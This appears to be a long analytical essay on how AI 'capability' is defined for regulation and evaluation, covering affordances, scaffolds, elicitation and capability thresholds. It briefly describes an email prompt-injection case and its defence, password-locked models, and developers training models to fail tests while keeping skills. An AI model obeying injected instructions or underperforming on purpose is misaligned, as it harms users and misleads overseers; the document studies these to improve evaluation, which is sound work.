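Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) defines an AI system as the model together with any retrieval database and certain prompts, including standing instructions and the prompts a scaffold uses. A retrieval database is a store of documents that software searches for passages to give the model. The definition includes these additions because they can change whether a system is safe to deploy. For example, a model with no skill at cyberattacks may gain some if its standing instructions contain the documentation for attack software.

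Affordances are outside the system and include internet access, programs that run code, robotic equipment, and the number of people who can use the system. Sharkey and colleagues also treat guardrails, such as content filters, as limits on affordances. In their view, removing the flaw-finding model's filter changes its affordances, just as connecting it to the internet does.

They then define three sets of behaviours. Let F be a set of affordances and B(F) be everything useful the system could do with F. Let F₀ be the affordances it has now.

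- Its contextual capabilities, C, are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. So C = B(F₀).
- Its reachable capabilities, R, are what it could do with those affordances and any others that it could eventually obtain from its present position. So R combines B(F₀) with B(F) for every F that the system could bring about.
- Its absolute capabilities, A, are what it could do "given any hypothetical set of available affordances". So A combines B(F) for every F whatsoever.

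Each set contains the one before it, so C ⊆ R ⊆ A. With all three restrictions on, the flaw-finding model has a very small C. R would be larger if the model could talk a user into connecting it to the internet. A includes the attack on the live server whether or not the model could do that.

Sharkey and colleagues give an example of each set. A trained chatbot that is saved in cold storage and not loaded onto any computer has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual or reachable one. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet access has the absolute capability to browse, but not the contextual one. GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers itself, but if it can browse the web, six-digit addition is a reachable capability because it can find and use an online calculator.

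Someone deciding how to guard a model would want the absolute notion, because a thief could load the stored chatbot in minutes, as easily as the developer could. They would want it during training too. A language model learning from a fixed collection of text can only predict the next piece of that text, so its contextual capabilities stay small while its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal.

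The addition example is harder to classify. Sharkey and colleagues class the addition as reachable and not contextual, presumably because the system has to obtain the calculator. But someone could argue that a system with a browser already has every public web page among its affordances, which would make the addition contextual. A rule would have to specify when using one affordance becomes obtaining another. This would matter in practice because a test of contextual capabilities might stop at the home page.

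### A system that only passes messages

The larger problem is the phrase "any hypothetical". Imagine a program that sends whatever a user types to a much stronger AI system and shows the user the reply. The program itself can't do arithmetic, write code or answer a question about chemistry. But under the framework, access to the stronger system can count as a hypothetical affordance, since Sharkey and colleagues list other language models among the things that can receive a system's outputs. A later Apollo report, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), explicitly gives the ability to prompt other AI systems as an example of an affordance.

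With that affordance, the program can do anything the stronger system can do. If the stronger system needs a terminal to break into a server, we can suppose that it has one. So every absolute capability of the stronger system is also an absolute capability of the program. And because the affordances may be hypothetical, the stronger system doesn't have to exist. Every program that can pass messages therefore has every absolute capability that any system could have.

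Sharkey and colleagues can't have intended this. They recommend more auditing as a system's absolute capabilities increase, and they say that training increases them. Neither idea makes sense if a mail forwarder is already at the maximum. They also assume a narrower meaning when they discuss interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. They argue that if we could observe that a system had no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, we could predict that it couldn't explain how to make a bioweapon. That prediction fails if the system could be given any affordance, because one possible affordance is access to a library.

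They could reply that the stronger system breaks into the server and the program merely forwards text. But that is hard to reconcile with the addition example, in which the calculator does the adding and the browsing system gets credit for it. Treating the two cases differently requires a test of what an enabler contributes.

### The same manual in two places

Suppose an AI system could use a tool for breaking into servers if it read the tool's 40-page manual. The developer adds the manual to the system's retrieval database. According to Sharkey and colleagues, changing the database, for example by adding information about cyber offence, can change a system's absolute capabilities. Now suppose the developer instead gives the system a browser, and the manual is on a public web page. The system reads the same 40 pages and learns to use the tool. But the browser is an affordance, so the system's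 absolute capabilities stay constant and only its contextual and reachable capabilities grow.

If absolute capabilities cover every hypothetical affordance, they include what the system could do with a browser and a web page containing the manual. The system therefore had the absolute capability to use the tool before the developer added the manual to the database, so adding it can't have given the system that capability. This contradicts what Sharkey and colleagues say about databases, so they need to drop either that claim or the phrase "any hypothetical".

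They count databases as part of the system because a system with different stored text computes a different function of what the user types, even if the weights are the same. The case for this is stronger for some designs than for others. In one design they discuss, software copies the relevant passages into the prompt, much as a user could by hand. In another, called RETRO, the developer trains the network to draw on database entries through its internal layers. They regard the first kind of database as part of the system and the second as part of the model itself.

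There is also a practical reason to treat a database differently from the web. A developer chooses what goes into its database, and an auditor can inspect a fixed collection once, whereas nobody can inspect the whole web. But this reason weakens when a database grows while the system is running, and Sharkey and colleagues accept that such databases are harder to audit. It also concerns who controls the manual, not what the system can do.

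This matters little for the paper's auditing scheme, because Sharkey and colleagues recommend a new audit after a change to either the database or the affordances. It matters more for a capability threshold. If a developer promised stronger safeguards whenever a system's absolute capabilities crossed some line, adding the manual to the database could trigger them, but connecting the system to the web page would not.

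### Which enablers to admit

Both problems arise from admitting every possible enabler, so the natural fix is to admit only some. Let K be the class of enablers an evaluator is willing to assume. The system's capabilities relative to K are everything it could do with some set of affordances drawn from K. If K contains only what the system has now, these are its contextual capabilities, and if K contains everything conceivable, they are its absolute capabilities as Sharkey and colleagues define them.

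The evaluator could limit K to enablers that someone could supply for less than a set amount of money or effort. This excludes imaginary superintelligent helpers and factories built for the occasion. Harding and Sharadin make a similar suggestion about further training, which on their account produces a new model. If a small amount of training is enough to make a model succeed, they suggest, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability, and the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the capability is to elicit. Evaluators could assess tools in the same way. But this limit doesn't exclude the message-passing program, since access to a strong commercial model is cheap.

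The evaluator could instead admit only general enablers, which help with a wide range of tasks and contain nothing specific to the task in question. This rule would admit a terminal, a browser and a calculator but exclude the 40-page manual and a ready-made attack script. It is closer to what people mean when they say that a system already has the skill and needs only ordinary equipment. But a strong general-purpose AI system is about as general as an enabler can be, so the message-passing program would still count as having the capability. The evaluator must therefore also require that the enabler could not do the task for anyone who simply forwards the request.

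K could also include only enablers that exist and that the relevant people could get. This suits estimating risk, but it makes a system's capabilities depend on the date. An unchanged model in storage could gain the capability to attack power stations when another company releases a new tool. The coma patient whose recovery depends on which treatments exist raises the same issue. Availability also varies from person to person, so the evaluator has to specify whether K covers the enablers available to a website user or to someone who has stolen the weights.

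In practice an evaluator would probably combine these limits into one claim, for example that the system can break into a certain kind of server with a terminal, a browser and publicly available software costing less than $1,000, and without help from a stronger model. This is longer than "the system can break into servers", but another evaluator could check it.

Stix and colleagues keep the same boundary around the system but replace the sweeping phrase with a milder one. They describe a system's capabilities as what it can do under ideal conditions, when it is "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced". They call capabilities and propensities intrinsic, and affordances, permissions and the deployment context extrinsic. On their account, a system's capability has an upper limit, and how close the system can get to it depends partly on its affordances. Someone still has to decide which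 resources are sufficient and which are excessive, much as the defender of natural potentialities had to decide which conditions are ordinary. However, "sufficiently resourced" sounds more restrained than "any hypothetical", and readers are unlikely to think it covers a superintelligent helper.

A more radical repair is to give up on an absolute notion of capability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. In the notation above, a capability is then always B(F) for some F that the evaluator has written down. This definition handles the message-passing program, because the report would mention the stronger system it was connected to. Its weakness is that a developer who tests a model without tools can correctly report that it lacks a capability under that protocol, and the definition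 includes no standard for judging whether the protocol was adequate.

### Actions, functions and authority

Many engineers use "capability" to mean something closer to the tools themselves. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for organisations that deploy AI agents. The framework defines capabilities as the actions an agent can carry out autonomously with the tools and resources it has access to, such as running code, searching the internet, managing files and making payments. It treats internet access as a capability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues treat it as an affordance.

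The word "autonomously" narrows the definition. An agent that drafts press releases for a person to approve doesn't have the capability that Khoo and colleagues call official communication, which requires publishing directly, without human oversight. The same agent would gain the capability if it were connected to the press office's mailing list and allowed to send, even if its writing stayed the same.

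This makes sense for Khoo and colleagues, who want a bank or a ministry to match its controls to what its agents can do. They point out that a list of individual tools would be very hard to maintain, because several products provide web search and a single connection to a code repository allows many different actions. Grouping tools by the action they make possible gives a shorter and more stable list. But the resulting capabilities are roughly contextual ones, so the list is little help in predicting what would happen if somebody stole the model.

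They also call the model itself an affordance, along with the agent's instructions, memory and tools, because they count whatever makes an action possible as an affordance. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) instead treats affordances as relations between an organism's abilities and features of its environment, and develops this view into a formula stating that an object affords an action to a particular agent in a particular environment. On this view, a terminal affords nothing to a system that can't write commands. Sharkey and colleagues describe a system's affordances and abilities as orthogonal, but if affordances are relations of this kind, it would be impossible to vary the two independently.

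*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) goes further than Khoo and colleagues and counts tools, software services and even human-assisted processes as capabilities. An external enabler is then another capability, and the interesting question is what a combination can do. Engineers sometimes draw capabilities as a network of arrows, in which an arrow means that having one capability is enough to obtain another. According to the paper, such a network can't directly represent two capabilities that together produce a third when neither could do so alone. For example, the flaw-finding model needs both its skill and a terminal to produce a tested attack. As with Vetter's joint potentialities, there is no need to decide which of the two the result belongs to. This approach is useful for analysing a whole system, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the model alone meets a threshold.

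In computer security, a capability can mean a grant of authority. A program holds a capability if it has been given the right to use some resource, such as a file or a payment system, however skilfully it would use it. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) apply this idea to AI agents and treat each tool an agent can see as a temporary grant of authority. They appeal to the principle of least privilege, under which a component should hold only the authority its current task requires.

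Iyer and Suresh Babu give the example of an email agent asked to summarise a message. If the agent can also see the tools for sending, forwarding and deleting email, a malicious instruction hidden in the message might trick it into using them. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Their method shows the agent a risky tool only when the next steps of the task need it and a trusted check has authorised its use. In tests with seven commercially hosted models, the method prevented hidden instructions from triggering the risky tools they targeted, and the agents could still complete tasks for which the tools were authorised. The protection failed when the hidden text could forge the authorisation.

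Minimising capability in this sense doesn't change the model. An agent that loses its sending tool still knows as much about writing email as before. Iyer and Suresh Babu also use "capability" to mean a model's skill at choosing the right tool and calling it correctly. A system can have either kind of capability without the other. The flaw-finding model with all three restrictions on has only the skill. Another model might know nothing about security, even though its owner has given it a terminal, internet access and permission to attack a test server.

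| Sense of "capability" | Flaw-finding model, all restrictions on | Unskilled model with tools and permission |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Harding and Sharadin) | Yes, if a terminal and internet access may be among the background conditions | No, unless a stronger system's work counts as its own |
| Absolute (Sharkey and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the affordances may include a stronger system |
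| Contextual (Sharkey and colleagues) | No | No |
| Actions over available tools (Khoo and colleagues) | No | It can run code and use the internet, but the attack fails |
| Grant of authority (computer security) | No | Yes |

An administrator deciding which agents may access the server would reasonably worry about the unskilled model, which might damage something by accident or obey a malicious instruction. Someone protecting the weights from theft would worry about the flaw-finding model, because a thief could supply the tools much more easily than the skill.

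## When does an enabler reveal a capability, and when does it supply one?

A language model that fails at long multiplication may succeed if it has room to write out its working, and will succeed if it has a calculator. Both changes raise its score, but most people would say that the writing space revealed something the model could already do, while the calculator did the multiplication. It is harder to classify a scaffold with a memory, a planner and a terminal, because it may reveal some capabilities and supply others.

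Evaluators can ask what kind of obstacle an enabler removed. They can also run more tests, changing one part of the setup at a time.

### Which failures to repair before scoring

METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, published guidelines in 2024 that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. The evaluator first gives the model basic equipment, including a command line, space to reason in writing, and a way to manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The evaluator then reads records of the model's failed attempts and assigns each failure to one of three categories.

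Spurious failures have little to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes them on nearly every task. For example, the agent's software might cut off part of the instructions by mistake. The model might refuse on ethical grounds, claim that it can't use the internet when it can, or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of its token budget left.

Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model might reason incorrectly about a tricky technical concept or struggle to use something it read earlier in the task.

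Tradeoff failures are easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but lead to careless mistakes on others. If a browsing tool can't read a website, someone could write code for that site, but no one could do this for every site.

| Failure | What evaluators do on the practice tasks | What they do on the final test |
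|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Make a good-faith effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Fix the most important ones without tailoring the fix to these tasks | Leave any that remain as failures, or treat them all as spurious |

Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's capability. If the flaw-finding model refuses 95 of 100 requests and succeeds on the other five, Harding and Sharadin would judge it only on those five. METR's guidelines would allow an evaluator to score it 100 out of 100, though rerunning the 95 refused requests with a version that doesn't refuse would be more informative.

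METR's treatment of missing knowledge fits the idea of admitting only general enablers. It classes a failure as spurious if the agent fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, since one piece of text added to every prompt would fix that, but as real if the agent needs a hint that helps only with a particular task.

METR also gives signs that a model's bad habit is spurious: an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot and correct it, and it keeps recurring in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are. The condition about expertise is a good way to separate revealing from supplying. If someone who knows nothing about network security can correct the agent's mistake, the correction can't have added any knowledge of network security. Whatever skill the agent then shows most likely came from the model.

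METR's category of real failures is less helpful because it includes failures caused by poor tooling if better tooling would take a lot of work to identify or build. A real failure therefore shows that the evaluators found no easy fix, but not necessarily that the model lacks the skill.

The categories also presuppose that the intended test conditions are already clear. If a sandbox is more restrictive than the evaluators intended, METR calls this a bug and tells them to fix it. But if a developer deliberately keeps the flaw-finding model off the internet, the guidelines don't settle whether the missing connection is an obstacle to remove or part of what is being tested.

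METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. As one check, it suggested trying the procedure on a password-locked model, which developers have trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Since the evaluators know the model has the skill, they can see whether their procedure recovers it.

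Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models, and less on the rest, in its work on time horizons (how long a task AI agents can complete). It treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

### Stored skill and help on the day

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, distinguishes capability from assistance by the amount of computation a system needs. Let w(r, q, λ) be the least work that a system in state r must do to reach quality q on a task, when it may receive at most λ symbols of extra input. If its budget for work is b, the system has the capability when

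w(r, q, λ) ≤ b.

Assistance is a change in the input that, with r and λ held fixed, lets the system succeed with less work or do better with the same work. For example, someone might tell an agent repairing a program which function is faulty, but not how to fix it. A chess engine's opening book is part of its state, so it contributes to the engine's capability, whereas a hint about the current position is assistance.

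Without the limit λ, an input could be long enough to contain the whole answer, and any system that can copy text would appear to have the capability. This is the same problem as with the message-passing program, and a tight limit on input is one way to prevent it.

Sunehag's distinction depends on what one counts as the system. A prompt that the scaffold writes for the model is the system's own work if the system is the whole workflow, but it is outside input, and possibly assistance, if the system is only the model. Sunehag leaves this choice open and asks only that people keep it fixed throughout a comparison. They can then measure what a component contributes by removing it and changing nothing else.

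A scaffold that makes repeated attempts can reveal a capability or supply part of one, depending on how hard it is to recognise a right answer. In one of Sunehag's examples, a model succeeds on 1 attempt in 10. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which first exceeds 90% at 22 attempts. Another version of the model, which succeeds on 2 attempts in 5, needs only five attempts to pass 90%. A loop that retries 22 times can therefore turn a score of 10% into one above 90% without containing any part of the solution, so it seems to reveal what the model can do. But the loop also has to recognise the right answer. This is easy when the task is to write a program that breaks into a server, because the program either works or doesn't. It is much harder for a laboratory protocol, and a tool that could pick out the one good protocol among 22 would be supplying much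 of the expertise.

### Taking the enabler away

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes withdrawing the scaffold in stages. The evaluator tests the system with everything connected, then with degraded support (for instance, 30% of the entries in its database corrupted), and then with none. Reynolds calls a scaffold compensating if performance falls by less than 20 percentage points at each stage and the system keeps roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A contorting scaffold stands in for a missing ability, and performance falls by more than 30 points when it is degraded or collapses almost completely when it is removed.

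Reynolds illustrates this with made-up figures for two systems that both score 80% on retrieving information. One system's score falls to 70% and then 65%, so its scaffold is compensating. The other's falls to 45% and then 20%, so its scaffold is contorting. If a system scores 90% with a contorting scaffold and 45% without it, Reynolds would credit the system with only 45%.

These proposed cut-offs are not based on measurements, and a fall of 25 points fits neither description. But the general idea suits Reynolds's purpose of measuring general intelligence. If a system loses everything it has learned when someone deletes its notes, it seems to lack something that an intelligent agent should have.

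Taking an enabler away shows how much a system depends on it, but this test is less suitable for deciding whose skill produced the result. A pianist can't perform a prelude without a piano, even though the skill is the pianist's. To learn whether the enabler supplied the capability, we have to see what others can do with it.

### Swap the model and keep the tool

Suppose an evaluator has a security toolkit containing a terminal, a debugger and a library of ready-made attacks on known flaws. Task A is to break into a server with a flaw that the library covers. Task B is to break into a server with a flaw that nobody has published. The evaluator tests a strong model and a weak one on both tasks, with these imaginary results:

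| | Task A, no toolkit | Task A, toolkit | Task B, no toolkit | Task B, toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 10% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Weak model | 2% | 70% | 2% | 5% |

The strong model has the same scores on both tasks, so an evaluator who tested only that model would write the same report about each. Reynolds's test would not distinguish the tasks either, because removing the toolkit lowers the strong model's score by 65 points on both.

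On task A, the toolkit raises the weak model's score by 68 points, almost to the strong model's level. The toolkit supplies nearly all of the capability, since a model only has to choose the right attack from a list. On task B, the weak model has the same terminal and debugger but gains only 3 points because it can't find the flaw. Here the toolkit reveals a capability that the strong model already has.

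Keeping the strong model away from attackers would do little to prevent task A, because a weak model with the toolkit does it nearly as well, but it would do much more to prevent task B.

The comparison can go wrong if the weak model fails for a spurious reason, such as typing commands in the wrong format. Its 5% score would not measure its skill at finding flaws, so evaluators should fix spurious failures in both models before comparing them. A weak model that was almost as good as the strong one would also be a problem, because it would do well on both tasks and make task B look like task A. It would be better to test several models of different strengths, along with a script that just forwards the task to the tool. If the script scores 70%, the tool is supplying the capability. This test would also catch the message-passing program.

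Even a clear result like the one on task B doesn't show that the strong model can do the task by itself, since it succeeds only 10% of the time without the toolkit. It also doesn't show how the models would compare if they used other tools. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that a test with a fixed scaffold shows which model does better in that configuration, while a test that gives each model its own optimised scaffold compares complete systems. They liken this to motor racing, where a test bench measures the engine, but a lap time also depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

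Evaluators can also vary the amount of help. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested agents on scientific problems after inserting steps from earlier runs into their histories. When the task was to build a machine-learning model that predicts chemical properties, one or two steps from a successful run were enough for agents to beat their usual performance. When the task was to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify unknown ions, or plan how to synthesise a compound, scores rose only when agents received all but the last one or two steps.

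In the first kind of task, the agents needed only a little help to do the rest themselves, so the help plausibly revealed something they could already do. In the others, the researchers had to provide nearly the whole solution, so it makes more sense to say that the researchers supplied the capability.

### Same model, different scaffold

Starace's study changed the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. It used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Starace planned three attempts at each question for every combination of five models and three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

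The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a full plan, which it then carries out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. It excludes runs affected by a software fault at Anthropic's end.

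| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest gap was for Opus on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The three Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the most capable of the three, depended on its scaffold the most.

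None of the scaffolds contained answers to the questions, so most of Opus's gain probably came from a capability it already had but didn't show with ReAct. The planner, actor and rater added only about 2 points to GPT-5.5's score on the harder questions. But GPT-5.5 scored above 75% on these questions with every scaffold, so it may already have been doing on its own what the extra structure helped Opus do.

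There are three reasons to be careful with the 28-point figure. Leaving out the runs that hit the software fault is reasonable, and METR's guidelines would class such faults as spurious, but the gap for Opus is only 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. Part of the 28 points may also come from the tools. The ReAct agents had a full web browser where the others had a search tool, and they had no text editor. The two more structured scaffolds shared one set of tools, and in Starace's statistical model they helped Opus by nearly the same amount. Finally, Starace ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model is already thinking at length.

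A larger effect appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher score also cost less to achieve, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

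According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's earlier, weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared this with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effect of a new model with that of a new harness. Switching from Sol to Astra with the same harness added 55 points, and changing Astra's harness added another 37.

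We can estimate the missing combination only roughly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, describes the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations, using Sol as its example. If the tripling applied to Sol's 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%, still far below Astra with either scaffold. The pattern would then resemble task B, where the enabler helps the strong model much more than the weak one.

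The contents of the scaffold support the same conclusion. The Provider Adapter gives Astra no information about the games. It preserves Astra's own earlier reasoning, which Sunehag would call a retained product of the system's own work, provided that the system's boundary includes the scaffold. Yet by Reynolds's cut-offs the Provider Adapter might well count as contorting, because replacing it with a weaker form of memory lowers Astra's score by 37 points. Reynolds would have a point if the question were whether Astra can remember things without support. But the question is whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so a failure to remember shouldn't count against it.

 

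### How much of a ranking belongs to the model

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether agent benchmarks would still rank models in the same order under other conditions. They analysed about 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and used 13 more benchmarks from another collection as a check. For a benchmark with n tasks and s scaffolds, they estimate the reliability of a ranking of models as

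V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(n·s)].

Each V is a variance, which measures how much the results differ for a given reason. V(model) covers lasting differences between models, and V(model × scaffold) covers advantages that particular models get from particular scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences.

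Adding tasks shrinks every term that is divided by n, but it doesn't change V(model × scaffold)/s. Suppose V(model) and V(model × scaffold) are both 1 and the benchmark uses two scaffolds. Even with infinitely many tasks, reliability can't rise above 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. With four scaffolds, the limit is 0.8.

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. Adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

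Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the plausible range for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The difference between the ranking of systems and the ranking of models is much clearer.

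Two of their other findings are relevant to dangerous capabilities, although none of the benchmarks tests for them. Scaffolds often changed which tasks an agent solved without changing its total score much. An evaluator who cares about one task, such as attacking a power station's control system, could therefore get different results from two scaffolds with the same overall score. Hardy and colleagues also found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings, and a capability threshold usually depends on an absolute score.

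Ríos-García and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, using three models and two scaffolds. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for only 1.5%.

The results are compatible, because a factor's share of the variation depends on how much the experimenters vary it. Ríos-García and colleagues compared ReAct with another fairly simple loop, both with the same standard tools. Their models ranged from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released over a year later. Because the scaffolds were similar and the models very different, most of the variation was bound to come from the models. An experiment comparing agents with and without a terminal could easily have shown the reverse.

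The division of labour between model and scaffold also changes over time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which scaffolds used to handle. A scaffold that supplies planning to one model may therefore add nothing to its successor. To find out what an enabler contributes, evaluators have to repeat the comparison for each new model.

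### When the enabler is a person

A person can also be an enabler, by doing the laboratory work that a chatbot can't. As with the toolkit, we can ask whether this person only follows the model's instructions or supplies much of the skill.

The best evidence so far is the randomised laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which involved 153 novices and appeared in February 2026. Of the participants with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the whole series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person.

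With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. If ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. A rough calculation from the actual results is consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to nearly a threefold increase. The trial is good evidence that these models did not enable most novices to complete the work, but weak evidence that they didn't help.

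The trial provides even less evidence about the models' share of the skill. It compared novices with and without AI, so it measured what the AI added for them. To find out what the person adds, researchers would have to give the same model to people with different skills, such as novices, trained technicians and virologists. If technicians succeeded with the model but failed without it, the model would probably be supplying knowledge they lacked, while they supplied the practical skill.

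The low success rates in both groups suggest that something other than access to AI was the main obstacle. Practical skill is the obvious candidate, since AI did help non-experts write protocols in the separate study. But completion rates can't rule out other explanations. The models may have given bad advice, or the novices may have asked the wrong questions or misunderstood good answers. Some of these failures would be spurious in METR's sense. For instance, if a model could identify the right step but explained it badly, a small change to its instructions might fix this.

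No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published as of early October 2026. The 5.2% figure describes novices using models that are now more than a year old, and it doesn't measure what a trained technician could do with a current one.

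## Should an evaluation count a capability whose enabler is missing?

An evaluator switches off the flaw-finding model's filter, gives it a terminal and connects it to a test network. The model breaks into the network's servers in 75 of 100 attempts. A weaker model with the same tools nearly always fails, so most of the skill is the flaw-finding model's own. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that "can break into servers", which it measures as a score of 50% or more. But it is about to release the model with the filter on and without a terminal or internet access, and the promise doesn't specify test conditions, so someone has to decide whether the 75% score counts.

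If it counts, the developer owes the safeguards even though its users don't have the enablers. The case for counting it has four premises:

1. People can change a system's tools and permissions faster and more cheaply than they can train a new model.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a release or a theft.
3. If evaluators test a model only with the tools it has now, a developer can pass by leaving one out.
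4. A claim that a system is unable to cause harm needs an upper bound on what it could do, and a test with today's tools doesn't provide one.

The premises are largely independent, so someone who rejects one of them may still have to accept the conclusion.

### Tools change faster than models

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Giving a finished model access to a terminal may take only a software update. A developer that trains a new model every six months and updates its product every two weeks will release 13 versions of the product with each model. A test that uses the tools available at release covers the first version but may not cover any of the other 12.

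In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask developers to argue that a system will stay safe throughout a deployment window, which is a stated period during which it will operate. The argument has to cover the time after the system learns something new or someone modifies it.

The obvious reply is to test again whenever the tools change. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to change a system's affordances. This would catch a developer's own update before it reached anyone, but it would miss a user pasting the model's code into a terminal at home, because nobody submits a proposal for that. Anderljung and colleagues would have developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities appears, which covers users' tools as long as somebody notices them. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research,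 still listed as open questions which improvements in tools and techniques should trigger a new evaluation and how to detect them reliably.

So retesting is a good answer for tools that the developer connects, and a much weaker one for tools that other people connect.

### Nobody can recall the weights

METR gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do after a plausible amount of enhancement, instead of testing it as it is. One is that a thief or one of the developer's own employees may modify the model later, or anyone may if the weights are public.

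Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily undo its release. Anderljung and colleagues describe how researchers at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT by training Meta's LLaMA further on outputs from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The researchers later took their model offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for making another one stayed available. Someone can also steal a model before its developer deploys it, in which case restrictions on the eventual product make no difference.

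Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that someone will supply the missing enabler within a year, and that this would cause 50 units of harm. Publishing the weights then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, which the developer can't reduce later. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can add strict safeguards now, which would prevent the harm but lose 1 unit of usefulness, or it can wait and add them only if the enabler appears. If a quick response prevents 45 of the 50 units of harm, waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × (1 + 5) = 0.6 units, which is less than the 1 unit lost by adding safeguards now.

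With these numbers, the missing enabler is a good reason to keep the weights private but not yet to restrict the hosted product. This is also the best reply to the premise, which supports counting missing enablers when someone might get hold of the weights, but a developer that can protect its model and withdraw it quickly may reasonably wait. The reply depends heavily on how quickly the developer can respond. If the response prevented only half of the harm, the loss from waiting would be 0.1 × (1 + 25) = 2.6 units, and the developer should add the safeguards now.

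Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. Anderljung and colleagues call the open release of models an important public good because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models. Security researchers keep a newly found software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest treating dangerous capabilities the same way.

### Passing by leaving out a tool

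A developer that wants its model to stay below a threshold could test it without a terminal, or train it to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying skill. METR favors active elicitation partly because it makes this kind of gaming harder. An outside evaluator who trains the model a little and gives it good tools will often recover the skill.

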